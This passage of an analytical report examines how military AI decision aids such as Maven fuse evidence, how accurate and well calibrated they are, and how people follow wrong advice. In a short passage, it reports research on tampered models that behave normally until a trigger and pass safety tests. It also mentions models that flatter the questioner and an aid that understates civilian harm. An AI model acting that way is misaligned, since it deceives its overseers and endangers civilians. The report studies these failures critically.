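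A more cautious design uses the language model only to read documents. For each one, the model fills in a row with the source, time, place and claim, and ordinary fusion software then combines the rows using stated error rates. This design loses some of the model's ability to interpret one passage in light of another, and the model can still misread a document. But each misreading is recorded in a single row next to the original text, so an analyst can find it, correct it and rerun the calculation.

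## How a combined estimate becomes more certain than its evidence

Fusion software can calculate correctly and still report more certainty than the evidence supports. Its calculations depend on assumptions about where the reports came from, what the sensors could have detected and how old the records are, and the result usually doesn't show when an assumption is wrong.

### Double counting

In the launcher example, source A's report raised the probability of a launcher from 10 to 33 per cent. Suppose source B has no sensor of its own and relays A's report in different words. The evidence has not changed, so the probability should stay at 33 per cent. Software that treats the relayed report as a second sighting multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and arrives at 69 per cent. If it counts a third copy the same way, the estimate rises to 91 per cent.

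A combined estimate can become more certain than its evidence even when no one misreports anything. For example, a drone crew's sighting may appear in a patrol log, a daily intelligence summary and a chat channel. Because the three records have different authors and times, a system that processes all three may count the one sighting as three independent ones.

In a network, a report can also return to the unit that sent it. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls this "rumor propagation". *State Estimation* describes two agents that pass a single estimate back and forth, each time combining it with their own. Their calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero although no new data has come in. Suppose two headquarters start with the same position estimate, with a variance of 100 square metres, or a typical error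 of 10 metres. If they swap estimates and treat every swap as independent confirmation, the calculated variance halves each time. After five rounds both screens show a typical error of 1.8 metres, although the actual error is still typically 10 metres.

The false precision also makes the track harder to correct. A Kalman filter weights each new report according to the report's uncertainty and the track's calculated uncertainty. A report with a variance of 100 gets half the weight if the track's variance is also 100, but only about 3 per cent if the track's variance is calculated as 3, so the track continues nearly straight when the vehicle turns. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated a truck and a car that track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. When the fusion method did not account for the information those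 estimates shared, the combined estimate was fairly accurate at first, but its calculated uncertainty then became too small and it overshot the van's turn. They tested only one scenario, though they describe the result as typical.

Errors can coincide even if nobody passes on a report. Two trackers with separate sensors may both use a motion model in which a vehicle holds its speed. When the vehicle brakes, both predictions are wrong in the same direction. Sensors can also interfere with each other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* adds the case of a shared map. If the map shows a bridge 30 metres too far east, every position that units measure from the bridge is off by the same 30 metres, however well the positions agree.

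For written reports, the simplest remedy is to attach an identifier to each original observation and count each observation once. This is much harder in a tracking network. As Forsling and colleagues explain, the platforms exchange processed estimates instead of raw measurements, and with each prediction the information those estimates share mixes with uncertainty about how the vehicle has moved, so after a few steps nobody can subtract it.

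### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how far their errors overlap. Ordinary fusion assumes that the errors are independent and adds up the information in the two estimates, where information is the inverse of the variance:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates and P is the variance of the result. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

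1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1

For a position on a map, each variance is replaced by a matrix that describes the error in every direction. The software picks the ω that makes P smallest by some measure, such as total variance, and uses the same weights to combine the two positions.

When two independent position estimates each have a variance of 100 square metres, their combined variance is 50. If both come from one source, the variance stays at 100, because there is only one piece of evidence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same point with variances of 1 and 0.5. Covariance intersection gives 100 whatever the weight ω, which is correct for the shared source but twice the correct value for independent estimates.

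Most real cases lie in between. Suppose two headquarters each combine a reading from their own sensor with a satellite report that both received, and all three readings have a variance of 200. Each headquarters' estimate has a variance of 100. Counting every reading once would give a combined variance of 67. Ordinary fusion counts the satellite report twice and gives 50. Covariance intersection counts the satellite report once but gives each headquarters' own reading half weight, so the combined variance is 100.

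How much precision the method loses depends on how the two estimates differ. For a single quantity, it keeps the better estimate. Forsling and colleagues show that combining estimates with variances of 1 and 4 gives a variance of 1. Combining helps much more when each estimate is precise where the other is imprecise. If one radar locates a truck to within 10 metres north to south but only 50 metres east to west, and a second radar does the reverse, covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 14 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give about 10 metres, but that figure is correct only if the two radars' errors are independent.

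Covariance intersection guarantees that the combined estimate's stated uncertainty is never smaller than its actual uncertainty, however much the evidence behind the two original estimates overlaps. The guarantee holds only if neither original estimate understates its own uncertainty. The method therefore can't correct a track that was already overconfident, for example because a nearest-neighbour filter had been following the wrong truck.

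*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that no method gives a tighter guarantee for two estimates if their overlap is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter guarantee may exist. Funk and colleagues also find tighter bounds where engineers know which errors are independent. Military staffs probably often have partial knowledge of the overlap, since they may know that two units share a satellite feed without knowing what each unit did with it. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for completely unknown overlap as mature and partial knowledge as an active research area.

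Engineers can sometimes detect overconfidence without knowing where the vehicle was. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends checking how far new reports fall from the software's predictions, using the same squared distance that defines the gate. For positions on a flat map, this distance should average 2. If it averages 8, the errors are twice as large as the software calculates. A persistent mismatch means something is wrong, perhaps an overlooked correlation, a timing error or a bad figure for sensor noise. But the check needs fresh observations, because copies of an old report will agree closely with the track.

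### When silence is evidence

A sensor's failure to detect an object is evidence that the object is absent only to the extent that the sensor would have detected it if it were there. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a drone is approaching a base, and the base's radar, which never gives false alarms, shows nothing.

| Chance that the radar detects this kind of drone | Probability that one is approaching |
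|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 0% (radar off or facing elsewhere) | 5% |

The screen is empty in all three cases. Also, the relevant detection rate is the rate for this drone on this approach, which may be far below the radar's average.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Army's investigation, gives the timeline. Soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker gave the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. The drone hit the command post about 20 minutes later. No alarm sounded before the impact, and ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly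 Kuwait attack* quotes the Army's finding that the drone "had not been detected by radar or other defensive measures".

The soldiers had taken cover while a ballistic missile flew overhead, according to IBTimes UK's *Six US Service Members Killed in Kuwait After Hegseth Allegedly Overrode Warnings* (2026), which relays CBS News interviews. If the all-clear referred to that missile, it was good evidence that the missile had gone but poor evidence about drones. Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the drone had a jet engine, which US forces rarely encounter, and attacked vertically. The Army says US and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian strikes, but success against familiar drones is weak evidence of the chance of detecting one like this.

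People also disagree about how likely an attack was to begin with. The Army's report says intelligence had not rated the port a likely target, according to ABC News, but soldiers said they had seen intelligence that put it on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. In the table's second row, raising the starting figure from 5 to 20 per cent raises the result from 4 to 17 per cent.

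None of these accounts reports that AI played any role. The case shows that people using only radar and a loudspeaker can mistake an empty screen for a clear sky. The all-clear may still have been reasonable, since soldiers can't stay in a bunker indefinitely.

Databases have the same problem, because a map with no list of hospitals loaded looks the same as a map of an area that has none. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites the 2015 US strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the attacking aircraft's system, which contributed to the mistake.

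To distinguish unsearched ground from ground that a sensor searched without finding anything, software has to store where each sensor looked, when, and what it could have detected there. A map can then shade the two differently. This works for known gaps, but it would not have helped with a drone whose low chance of detection nobody had measured.

### Old records

Suppose 5 per cent of sites of a certain type change use each year and nobody updates the target database. The chance that an entry is still right after t years is 0.95ᵗ. That is about 0.70 after seven years and 0.49 after fourteen, when the entry is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

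An entry that reads "barracks" looks the same whether it is a week or seven years old, so it needs a date to help a planner or the software estimate how far to trust it. It also needs an expiry rule that sets when somebody must recheck the site before anyone uses the record. If planners accept at most a 10 per cent chance that an entry is out of date, they need to recheck this type of site every two years. A mobile launcher that has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any given hour reaches the same limit in two hours, so a single expiry period for the whole database makes little sense.

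A record's date must be the day someone last confirmed what the site was used for. Copying an entry into a new system or correcting its spelling gives the file a new date but no new evidence. A recent satellite photograph can also mislead, because it may confirm only that the building still stands. From above, a clinic in a former barracks may look like a barracks. If the software treats the photograph and the old record as two sources that agree, it will rate the record as more certain when the record actually needs checking. An outdated record is also at issue in the Minab school strike.

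The 5 per cent rate is an assumption, and war would probably raise it. Soldiers leave barracks that the enemy knows about, and displaced families move into empty buildings. An expiry period based on the peacetime rate could be much too long.

### Rare targets

A detector can classify 99 per cent of vehicles correctly and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are launchers. If the detector flags 99 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles, it flags about 10 launchers and 100 others, so only 9 per cent of its alerts are right.

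If half the vehicles in a test set were launchers, the same detector's alerts would be right 99 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, but an operator in that region can use only the first to judge how far to trust an alert. Software that scans a whole province instead of a known artillery position will usually find more launchers, but a larger share of its alerts will be false.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half of the alerts right. Adding a second detector with the original error rates would help more, as long as its errors were independent of the first detector's. If both flagged a vehicle, the probability that it was a launcher would be 91 per cent. If the second detector were a copy of the first and looked at the same image, the probability would still be 9 per cent, although the operator would see two systems agree.

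### Unknown objects and deception

A classifier with only two classes, launchers and cargo trucks, has to label a mobile drilling rig as one or the other. If the rig carries a long tube on a folding arm, a shape that appears in 2 of every 1,000 launcher images and 1 of every 100,000 truck images, the likelihood ratio is 200. This raises the probability of a launcher from 10 to 96 per cent, although such a tube is rare even among launchers. If the classifier also has a third class, "something else", which covers 1 per cent of vehicles and has such a tube one time in five, the probability of a launcher falls to 9 per cent.

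Engineers can add a class like this, or have the software leave an object unlabeled when it fits none of the known classes well. Either way, they have to guess how common unknown objects are and what they look like. Familiar objects can also be mislabeled. Holland Michel notes that subtle differences in how the data are collected can be enough to cause errors in machine-learning systems.

Classifying people raises a similar problem. Holland Michel describes SKYNET, a US data analysis system that rated a well-known journalist as very likely to belong to Al Qaeda because of his location and phone use. He scored higher than many actual members. A reporter who covers militants travels to the same places as they do and may speak to the same people, so more data of this kind could have made the wrong answer look stronger. People also make such mistakes without software. In December 2008, according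 to a Human Rights Watch report that Holland Michel cites, decision makers approved an airstrike on civilians in Gaza after mistaking oxygen tanks for rockets.

An enemy can deliberately mislead sensors with decoys. A decoy that fools two sensors gives their errors a common cause, so treating the sensors as independent has much the same effect as counting a relayed report twice. In the launcher example, A and B both report a launcher for 72 of every 100 launchers and 36 of every 900 other vehicles, so they are right 67 per cent of the time when they agree that a vehicle is a launcher. Suppose that 50 of those 900 vehicles are decoys that set off both sensors as often as real launchers do. The correct figure is then 51 per cent, but software using the old error rates still reports 67. Adding a third sensor that is as good as B, and that decoys also set off as often as launchers do, would raise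 the reported figure to 89 per cent but the correct one only to 62. Adding more such sensors could not raise the correct figure above 67 per cent, because there are only two launchers for every decoy.

The ICRC warns that enemies who behave unpredictably and deceptively can quickly make training data obsolete. Error rates estimated before a war are therefore likely to be too low, and engineers need to estimate them again during the fighting.

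### From a probability to a symbol

Suppose the software puts a "launcher" symbol on the map whenever the probability of a launcher exceeds 50 per cent. The reports from A and B in the example give 67 per cent, so the symbol appears. A second headquarters receives the symbol without the number, and its software records the launcher as 99 per cent certain because people usually treat symbols as facts.

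A new photograph then arrives that is ten times as likely if the vehicle is a cargo truck as if it is a launcher. The probability of a launcher should drop from 67 per cent to 17 per cent, but if the software starts from 99 per cent, it drops only to 91 per cent and the symbol stays on the map. Losing the number therefore hides the doubt from a reader and also changes what the software concludes from later evidence.

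Positions lose their margin of error in the same way. According to Holland Michel, early in the Iraq War US forces often located targets using coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres. The target could be anywhere in an area of more than three hectares, but a symbol on a map marks a single point.

A label could carry its probability, the leading alternative, the date of the last observation and the original sources, and receiving systems could reject labels that lack them. Showing all this to users is harder, and Holland Michel found no generally accepted standards for conveying uncertainty to them. A single number can't cover every kind of uncertainty either, since a vehicle's position and speed are measured in different units. He also argues that fusing inaccurate sources can increase the total uncertainty. In theory, an extra source with correctly stated errors should on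 average reduce uncertainty about the vehicle. But using a source also requires assumptions about its errors, age and independence, and the final score usually doesn't account for the chance that one of these is wrong.

### Small error rates and large numbers of targets

An error rate of 1 per cent over 1,000 targets means ten expected errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000, and the total will usually lie between 4 and 17. If they share a cause, such as a batch of old records, the expected number is still ten, but many lists of this size may contain no errors and one may contain dozens.

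A decision aid that lowers the error rate can also lead to more mistakes if it increases the number of targets selected. Suppose a staff selects 100 targets a month with an error rate of 5 per cent, then adopts an aid that cuts the rate to 1 per cent and allows the staff to select 1,000. The number of wrong targets rises from five to ten a month.

Few operators would notice the errors. If 50 operators each handle 20 of the 1,000 targets, and the errors are independent, about 41 will never encounter one.

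## Tests of image recognition and language models on poor or conflicting data

The 1 per cent error rate in the last example is far lower than the error rates publicly reported for Maven's image recognition. The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

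### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, says the objects were tanks and gives figures of 60 per cent for good weather and 30 per cent for snow. The human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven.

Other accounts attribute the drop to desert conditions rather than snow. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says that accuracy can fall in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* uses almost the same words and puts the desert figure below 30 per cent. The cause affects how to fix the problem, because snow and shifting sand call for different training images. These accounts may all go back to the one Bloomberg report, in which case the "30 per cent" figure is a single measurement repeated several times.

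"Accuracy" is also ambiguous because it could mean either the share of real tanks that the software finds or the share of its "tank" labels that are right. The Brennan Center's wording suggests the first, which leaves out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book, says that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

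Suppose both figures applied to an area of 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks. The software would find 30 of the tanks and make 1,000 false detections, so only about 3 per cent of its detections would be right. The two figures may come from different versions of the software, and the false detections may include objects other than tanks. Still, a user cannot tell from a 60 per cent detection rate alone how likely a given yellow box is to be right.

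The same ambiguity could explain conflicting reports of Maven's accuracy in its first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Software that finds 80 of 100 real objects but also marks 90 objects that aren't there would fit both descriptions. The trials may also have gone worse than early publicity suggested. Early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

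A score also depends on whether testers count frames or objects. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the first algorithms assessed each video frame separately, so their marks flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. A model that detects a truck in 60 per cent of frames would detect it at least once in five frames 99 per cent of the time if its misses were independent, but they rarely are in neighbouring frames, because a branch that hides the truck in one frame usually hides it in the next. Counting a truck as found after a single detection also makes false alarms more likely.

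A model's accuracy in one country is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the models had trouble with snow, and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A system that cannot recognise a tank without its turret may miscount the enemy's losses, even if the tank is no longer worth attacking.

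Engineers can fix some of these problems quickly. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Pentagon gathered more satellite images of Ukraine in 2022 and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 correctly labelled images. Of more than 1,500 algorithms, only about two dozen were eventually selected for use in Ukraine. Manson told Hendrix that even then the software "still wasn't good enough", though the wider platform proved very helpful.

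The 2024 figures are now old, and image recognition has improved since. CSIS says that "by all accounts" the Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. It reports that about 20 people in those exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, which is a measure of labour saved. The corps' 2022 record of passing 267 possible targets to Ukraine in one day is a measure of output. Neither figure measures how many targets the software identified correctly.

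None of the 2026 accounts gives a new overall error rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Kraus notes that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. People still cite the old figures partly because nobody has published better ones, but they are a poor guide to the software's accuracy today.

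The software has also outperformed people in some well-attested cases. During preparations for one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, whereas Maven detected him in under a second when its developers ran the same video. In Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. The software can therefore detect things people miss, but these cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

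### Measuring calibration

An accuracy figure of 60 per cent would be less dangerous if the software gave low scores to the detections it got wrong. To find out whether it does, testers usually calculate the expected calibration error. They sort the outputs into bins by confidence score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

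Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total number of outputs, and the sum runs over all the bins. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 detections in clear weather and 1,000 in snow.

| Average score | Detections, clear | Right, clear | Detections, snow | Right, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 90% | 400 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 65% | 400 | 35% |
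| 0.60 | 200 | 60% | 200 | 20% |

In clear weather the error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07. In snow it is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.40. The share of correct detections falls from 76.5 to 42 per cent, but the average score falls only from 0.835 to 0.82, so an operator who watched only the scores would hardly notice the drop in correct detections.

A low calibration error can hide serious faults. For example, a model might give every detection in a bin a score of 0.80. If half the detections come from desert images and are all correct, and the other half come from forest images and are correct 60 per cent of the time, then 80 per cent are correct overall. The bin adds nothing to the calibration error, although the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on forest images. Testers can find this fault by calculating the error separately for each terrain.

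The calibration measure also leaves out objects the software missed, because a missed tank has no confidence score. A model could miss 40 per cent of all tanks and still be perfectly calibrated on the ones it reports.

Testers need many examples to measure a model's accuracy. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and they check 25 detections, the measured rate will often be 8 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Reducing that typical error to 1 point takes 1,600 detections, and it is hard to identify that many vehicles with certainty in a war.

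### When weather, terrain or sensors change

Research on this problem grew quickly after Chuan Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* in 2017. They compared a 1998 network design with a 2016 one on the same images. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but much too confident.

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before converting them into probabilities. If there are two possible labels and their raw outputs differ by 3, the leading label gets a score of 0.95 without scaling. With T = 2, the difference becomes 1.5 and the score drops to 0.82. The leading label stays the same, so the method corrects confidence without affecting accuracy. Engineers choose T using images whose true labels they know, and in practice those images usually resemble the training set.

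In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested models on images progressively degraded with, for example, blur and noise. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and the models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Temperature scaling, which had corrected the confidence scores on clean images, no longer did so reliably. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally worked best, but their performance still declined.

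*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Matthias Minderer and colleagues, 2021) found that recent models were among the best calibrated and that their calibration worsened less when conditions changed. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Weijie Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested models that learn from images paired with text. It found that the models' scores needed correction, but that temperature scaling helped consistently, even when the type of image changed, and needed very few examples.

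A current model therefore may not become as overconfident in snow as a network from 2017. But these tests used public image collections, and a blurred photograph of a dog is a limited substitute for an image of a tank under a camouflage net. For battlefield software, the tests support the narrower conclusion that engineers need to recheck its scores whenever the setting changes. Probasco and colleagues likewise recommend testing under different operating conditions and telling users where a system performs badly. They add that people can sometimes, but not always, see a model's performance degrade.

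Enemies also change the battlefield deliberately, for example by camouflaging targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". This is a practitioner's estimate about drones in Ukraine, not Maven. Manson describes similar results with US drones. A Maven algorithm adapted for them sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but automatic target recognition had not been successful. She attributes part of the failure to late deliveries and the difficulty of installing software on many types of drone.

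### Lost and corrupted sensors

A system that fuses data from several sensors can in principle keep working after losing one. How well it works then probably depends on whether engineers trained it for that loss (see the earlier account of learned fusion). The best public tests come from self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

In 2023 Chongjian Ge and colleagues described MetaBEV, a design built to tolerate sensor failures. They used a score that combines how many objects a system finds with how accurately it places and describes them. When the lidar signal was missing, MetaBEV scored 35.5 percentage points higher than the standard version of BEVFusion, another model that combines sensor data. When the cameras were missing, MetaBEV still scored 69.2 per cent. A system with two sensors may therefore depend on one of them, and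 a test with both switched on will not show which.

The operator also needs the confidence scores to fall when a sensor fails. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, published in 2023 by Huan Ma and colleagues, tested this on models that classify using several kinds of input. When the researchers corrupted one input, the models' confidence sometimes rose. Their confidence tended to depend on only some of the inputs, so damage to the others did not reliably lower it.

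Ma and colleagues proposed a rule that a model's confidence should not increase when it loses an input. The rule is too strict for single cases. In the launcher example, losing source C correctly changes the best label from "other vehicle" at 60 per cent confidence to "launcher" at 67 per cent. But the rule makes sense on average, because a model that already makes the best use of its evidence can't become more accurate by having less of it. If average confidence rises across thousands of cases after a sensor fails, something is wrong with the confidence scores.

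A corrupted sensor is often harder to handle than a missing one. Software can detect that a camera has stopped sending pictures, but a camera that points half a degree too far left keeps sending clear ones, and places a truck four kilometres away about 35 metres from its real position. Tests that only switch sensors off don't measure how a system copes with misaligned sensors or with false signals from an enemy. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists spoofed sensor data among the ways an adversary could make a decision aid misidentify targets, but gives no measurements of how often it would work.

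### Language models and documents that disagree

Public measurements of the language models inside Maven cover speed. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The most informative published tests of language models' accuracy on incomplete or conflicting evidence use civilian questions. The models in those tests date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher on some of the tests.

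In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Han Wang and colleagues asked language models questions and gave them documents to answer from. Some questions had more than one valid answer because a name referred to several people or things, some documents contained false statements, and others were irrelevant. A model had to give every valid answer and none of the false ones. The best standard system, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, did this on only 32.6 per cent of the questions.

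The researchers got better results on two related tests when a separate copy of the model read each document, the copies debated their answers, and another model combined them. This is close to the cautious design described earlier, in which a model extracts claims from one document at a time. Reading the documents separately prevents one persuasive text from affecting how the others are read, but it doesn't establish which document is true, so three reports copied from one mistaken patrol would still look like a majority.

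Old documents can mislead a model even when it also has a current one. *HoH*, a 2025 test by Jie Ouyang and colleagues, mixed outdated and up-to-date versions of facts. The outdated text distracted models from the right answer and sometimes led them to give an outdated one. If the same weakness applied to intelligence files, adding last month's survey of a site would not be enough to stop a ten-year-old record from misleading the model. Someone would have to remove the old record or clearly mark it.

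When the documents don't contain the answer, a model should say so. In *Sufficient Context*, also from 2025, Hailey Joren and colleagues studied whether models do this. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the documents held enough information, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the documents did not. Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time with no documents and 66 per cent of the time with insufficient ones. Irrelevant material seems to have made it more willing to answer.

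That result matters for a platform with well over a hundred data sources, because a search across so many will nearly always return something. An analyst who asks what is inside a particular warehouse may get ten passages about the street, the owner and a similar warehouse nearby. None of them answers the question, but a language model could easily write a plausible answer from them.

*AbstentionBench*, published in 2025 by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Larger models were little better at declining to answer when they should. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which such training concentrates. Careful instructions helped but did not solve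 the problem.

One explanation is that developers reward guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

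| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By the usual scoring, o4-mini is slightly better than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But when GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above that. A military tester could set the threshold according to the harm a wrong answer would do, making it much higher for questions about a target's identity than for questions about a spare part's location.

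Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions that Long Phan and colleagues published in 2025, required models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent with each answer. GPT-4o got about 3 per cent of the questions right, with a calibration error of about 90 percentage points. GPT-5 later got about 25 per cent right, with an error of 50 points, which is much better but still too large for an operator to take its stated confidence at face value. The questions were chosen to defeat the models of the time, so the results make overconfidence look worse than it would on routine work. Intelligence questions about a concealed enemy may be closer to the exam than to routine work, but nobody has shown this publicly.

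Tests in military settings are scarcer and measure something different. In 2024, Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues ran simulated crises and asked five language models for free-form recommendations. Each model's answers differed in substance when the researchers repeated the same question. A commander would have to repeat a question to see this variation, and even identical answers could all be wrong.

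The wording of the question can also bias the answer. Manson told Bateman that models tend to agree with the questioner. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of an aid that understates civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They say researchers have observed the failures they list in experiments, but they give no rates for military tasks. A simple test would be to give a model the same file twice, asking first for evidence that the truck is a launcher and then for evidence that it is not, and compare the probabilities it states.

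### Secrecy, adaptation and the human partner

Armed forces may well have much better results than these, because they hold the classified images and can test the exact model that a unit uses. Outsiders cannot tell whether such tests exist for a given tool or what the results were. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the commercial models in Maven may not have been tested enough for reliability and security. The US defence act for 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing in the meantime. Tools have been fielded without such checks before. A review cited by Probasco and colleagues found that few models of tactics or operations had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

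A fixed set of test data cannot represent an enemy who reacts to the software, for example by changing its decoys once a model has learned to recognise them. Someone who tampers with a model can also train it to behave normally until a particular signal appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which such behaviour survived standard safety measures, including attempts by testers to provoke it. A good test score is weak evidence against such sabotage, because the tampered model is designed to pass the test.

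Adding the software's accuracy to the analyst's does not give their combined accuracy. Suppose Maven finds 60 per cent of tanks and an analyst working alone finds 84 per cent. At least one of them will find 94 per cent of the tanks if their misses are independent, but only 84 per cent if Maven finds only tanks that the analyst would have found anyway. Achieving the higher figure also requires the analyst to keep every correct finding when the software disagrees and to check the areas it leaves unmarked as carefully as when working alone.

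## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

Researchers can measure misplaced confidence by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which compared people who flew a flight simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions.

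### Missed events and false prompts in a simulated flight

The participants were 80 students. Their main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the right button when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a more detailed report on the experiment for NASA, the experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes. They also told the students that the gauges and the map were always right.

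The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The extra misses are errors of omission. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65 per cent), although the instruments on the same screen contradicted every one. These are errors of commission. Only one student followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23 per cent followed all six.

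In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the events the aid got wrong, but the NASA report shows that participants with the aid did better across all events. The middle row of the table is the last row minus the first.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
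| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 (47%) | 11.8 (99%) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall because it was usually right. At these response rates, an aid that failed on about 20 of the 100 events would have brought no benefit. The total also counts every event equally. A military decision aid that helped a crew find ten more trucks but led it to attack one bus would score better and could still do more harm than good.

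The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They put it at about 81 per cent for announcing events and 82 per cent for giving correct prompts, when both figures were 94 per cent, so excessive faith in the computer is a poor explanation for their errors. Those who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it gave more wrong prompts followed fewer of them. But the students answered these questions after the flights, and someone who had followed several wrong prompts without noticing would naturally report few.

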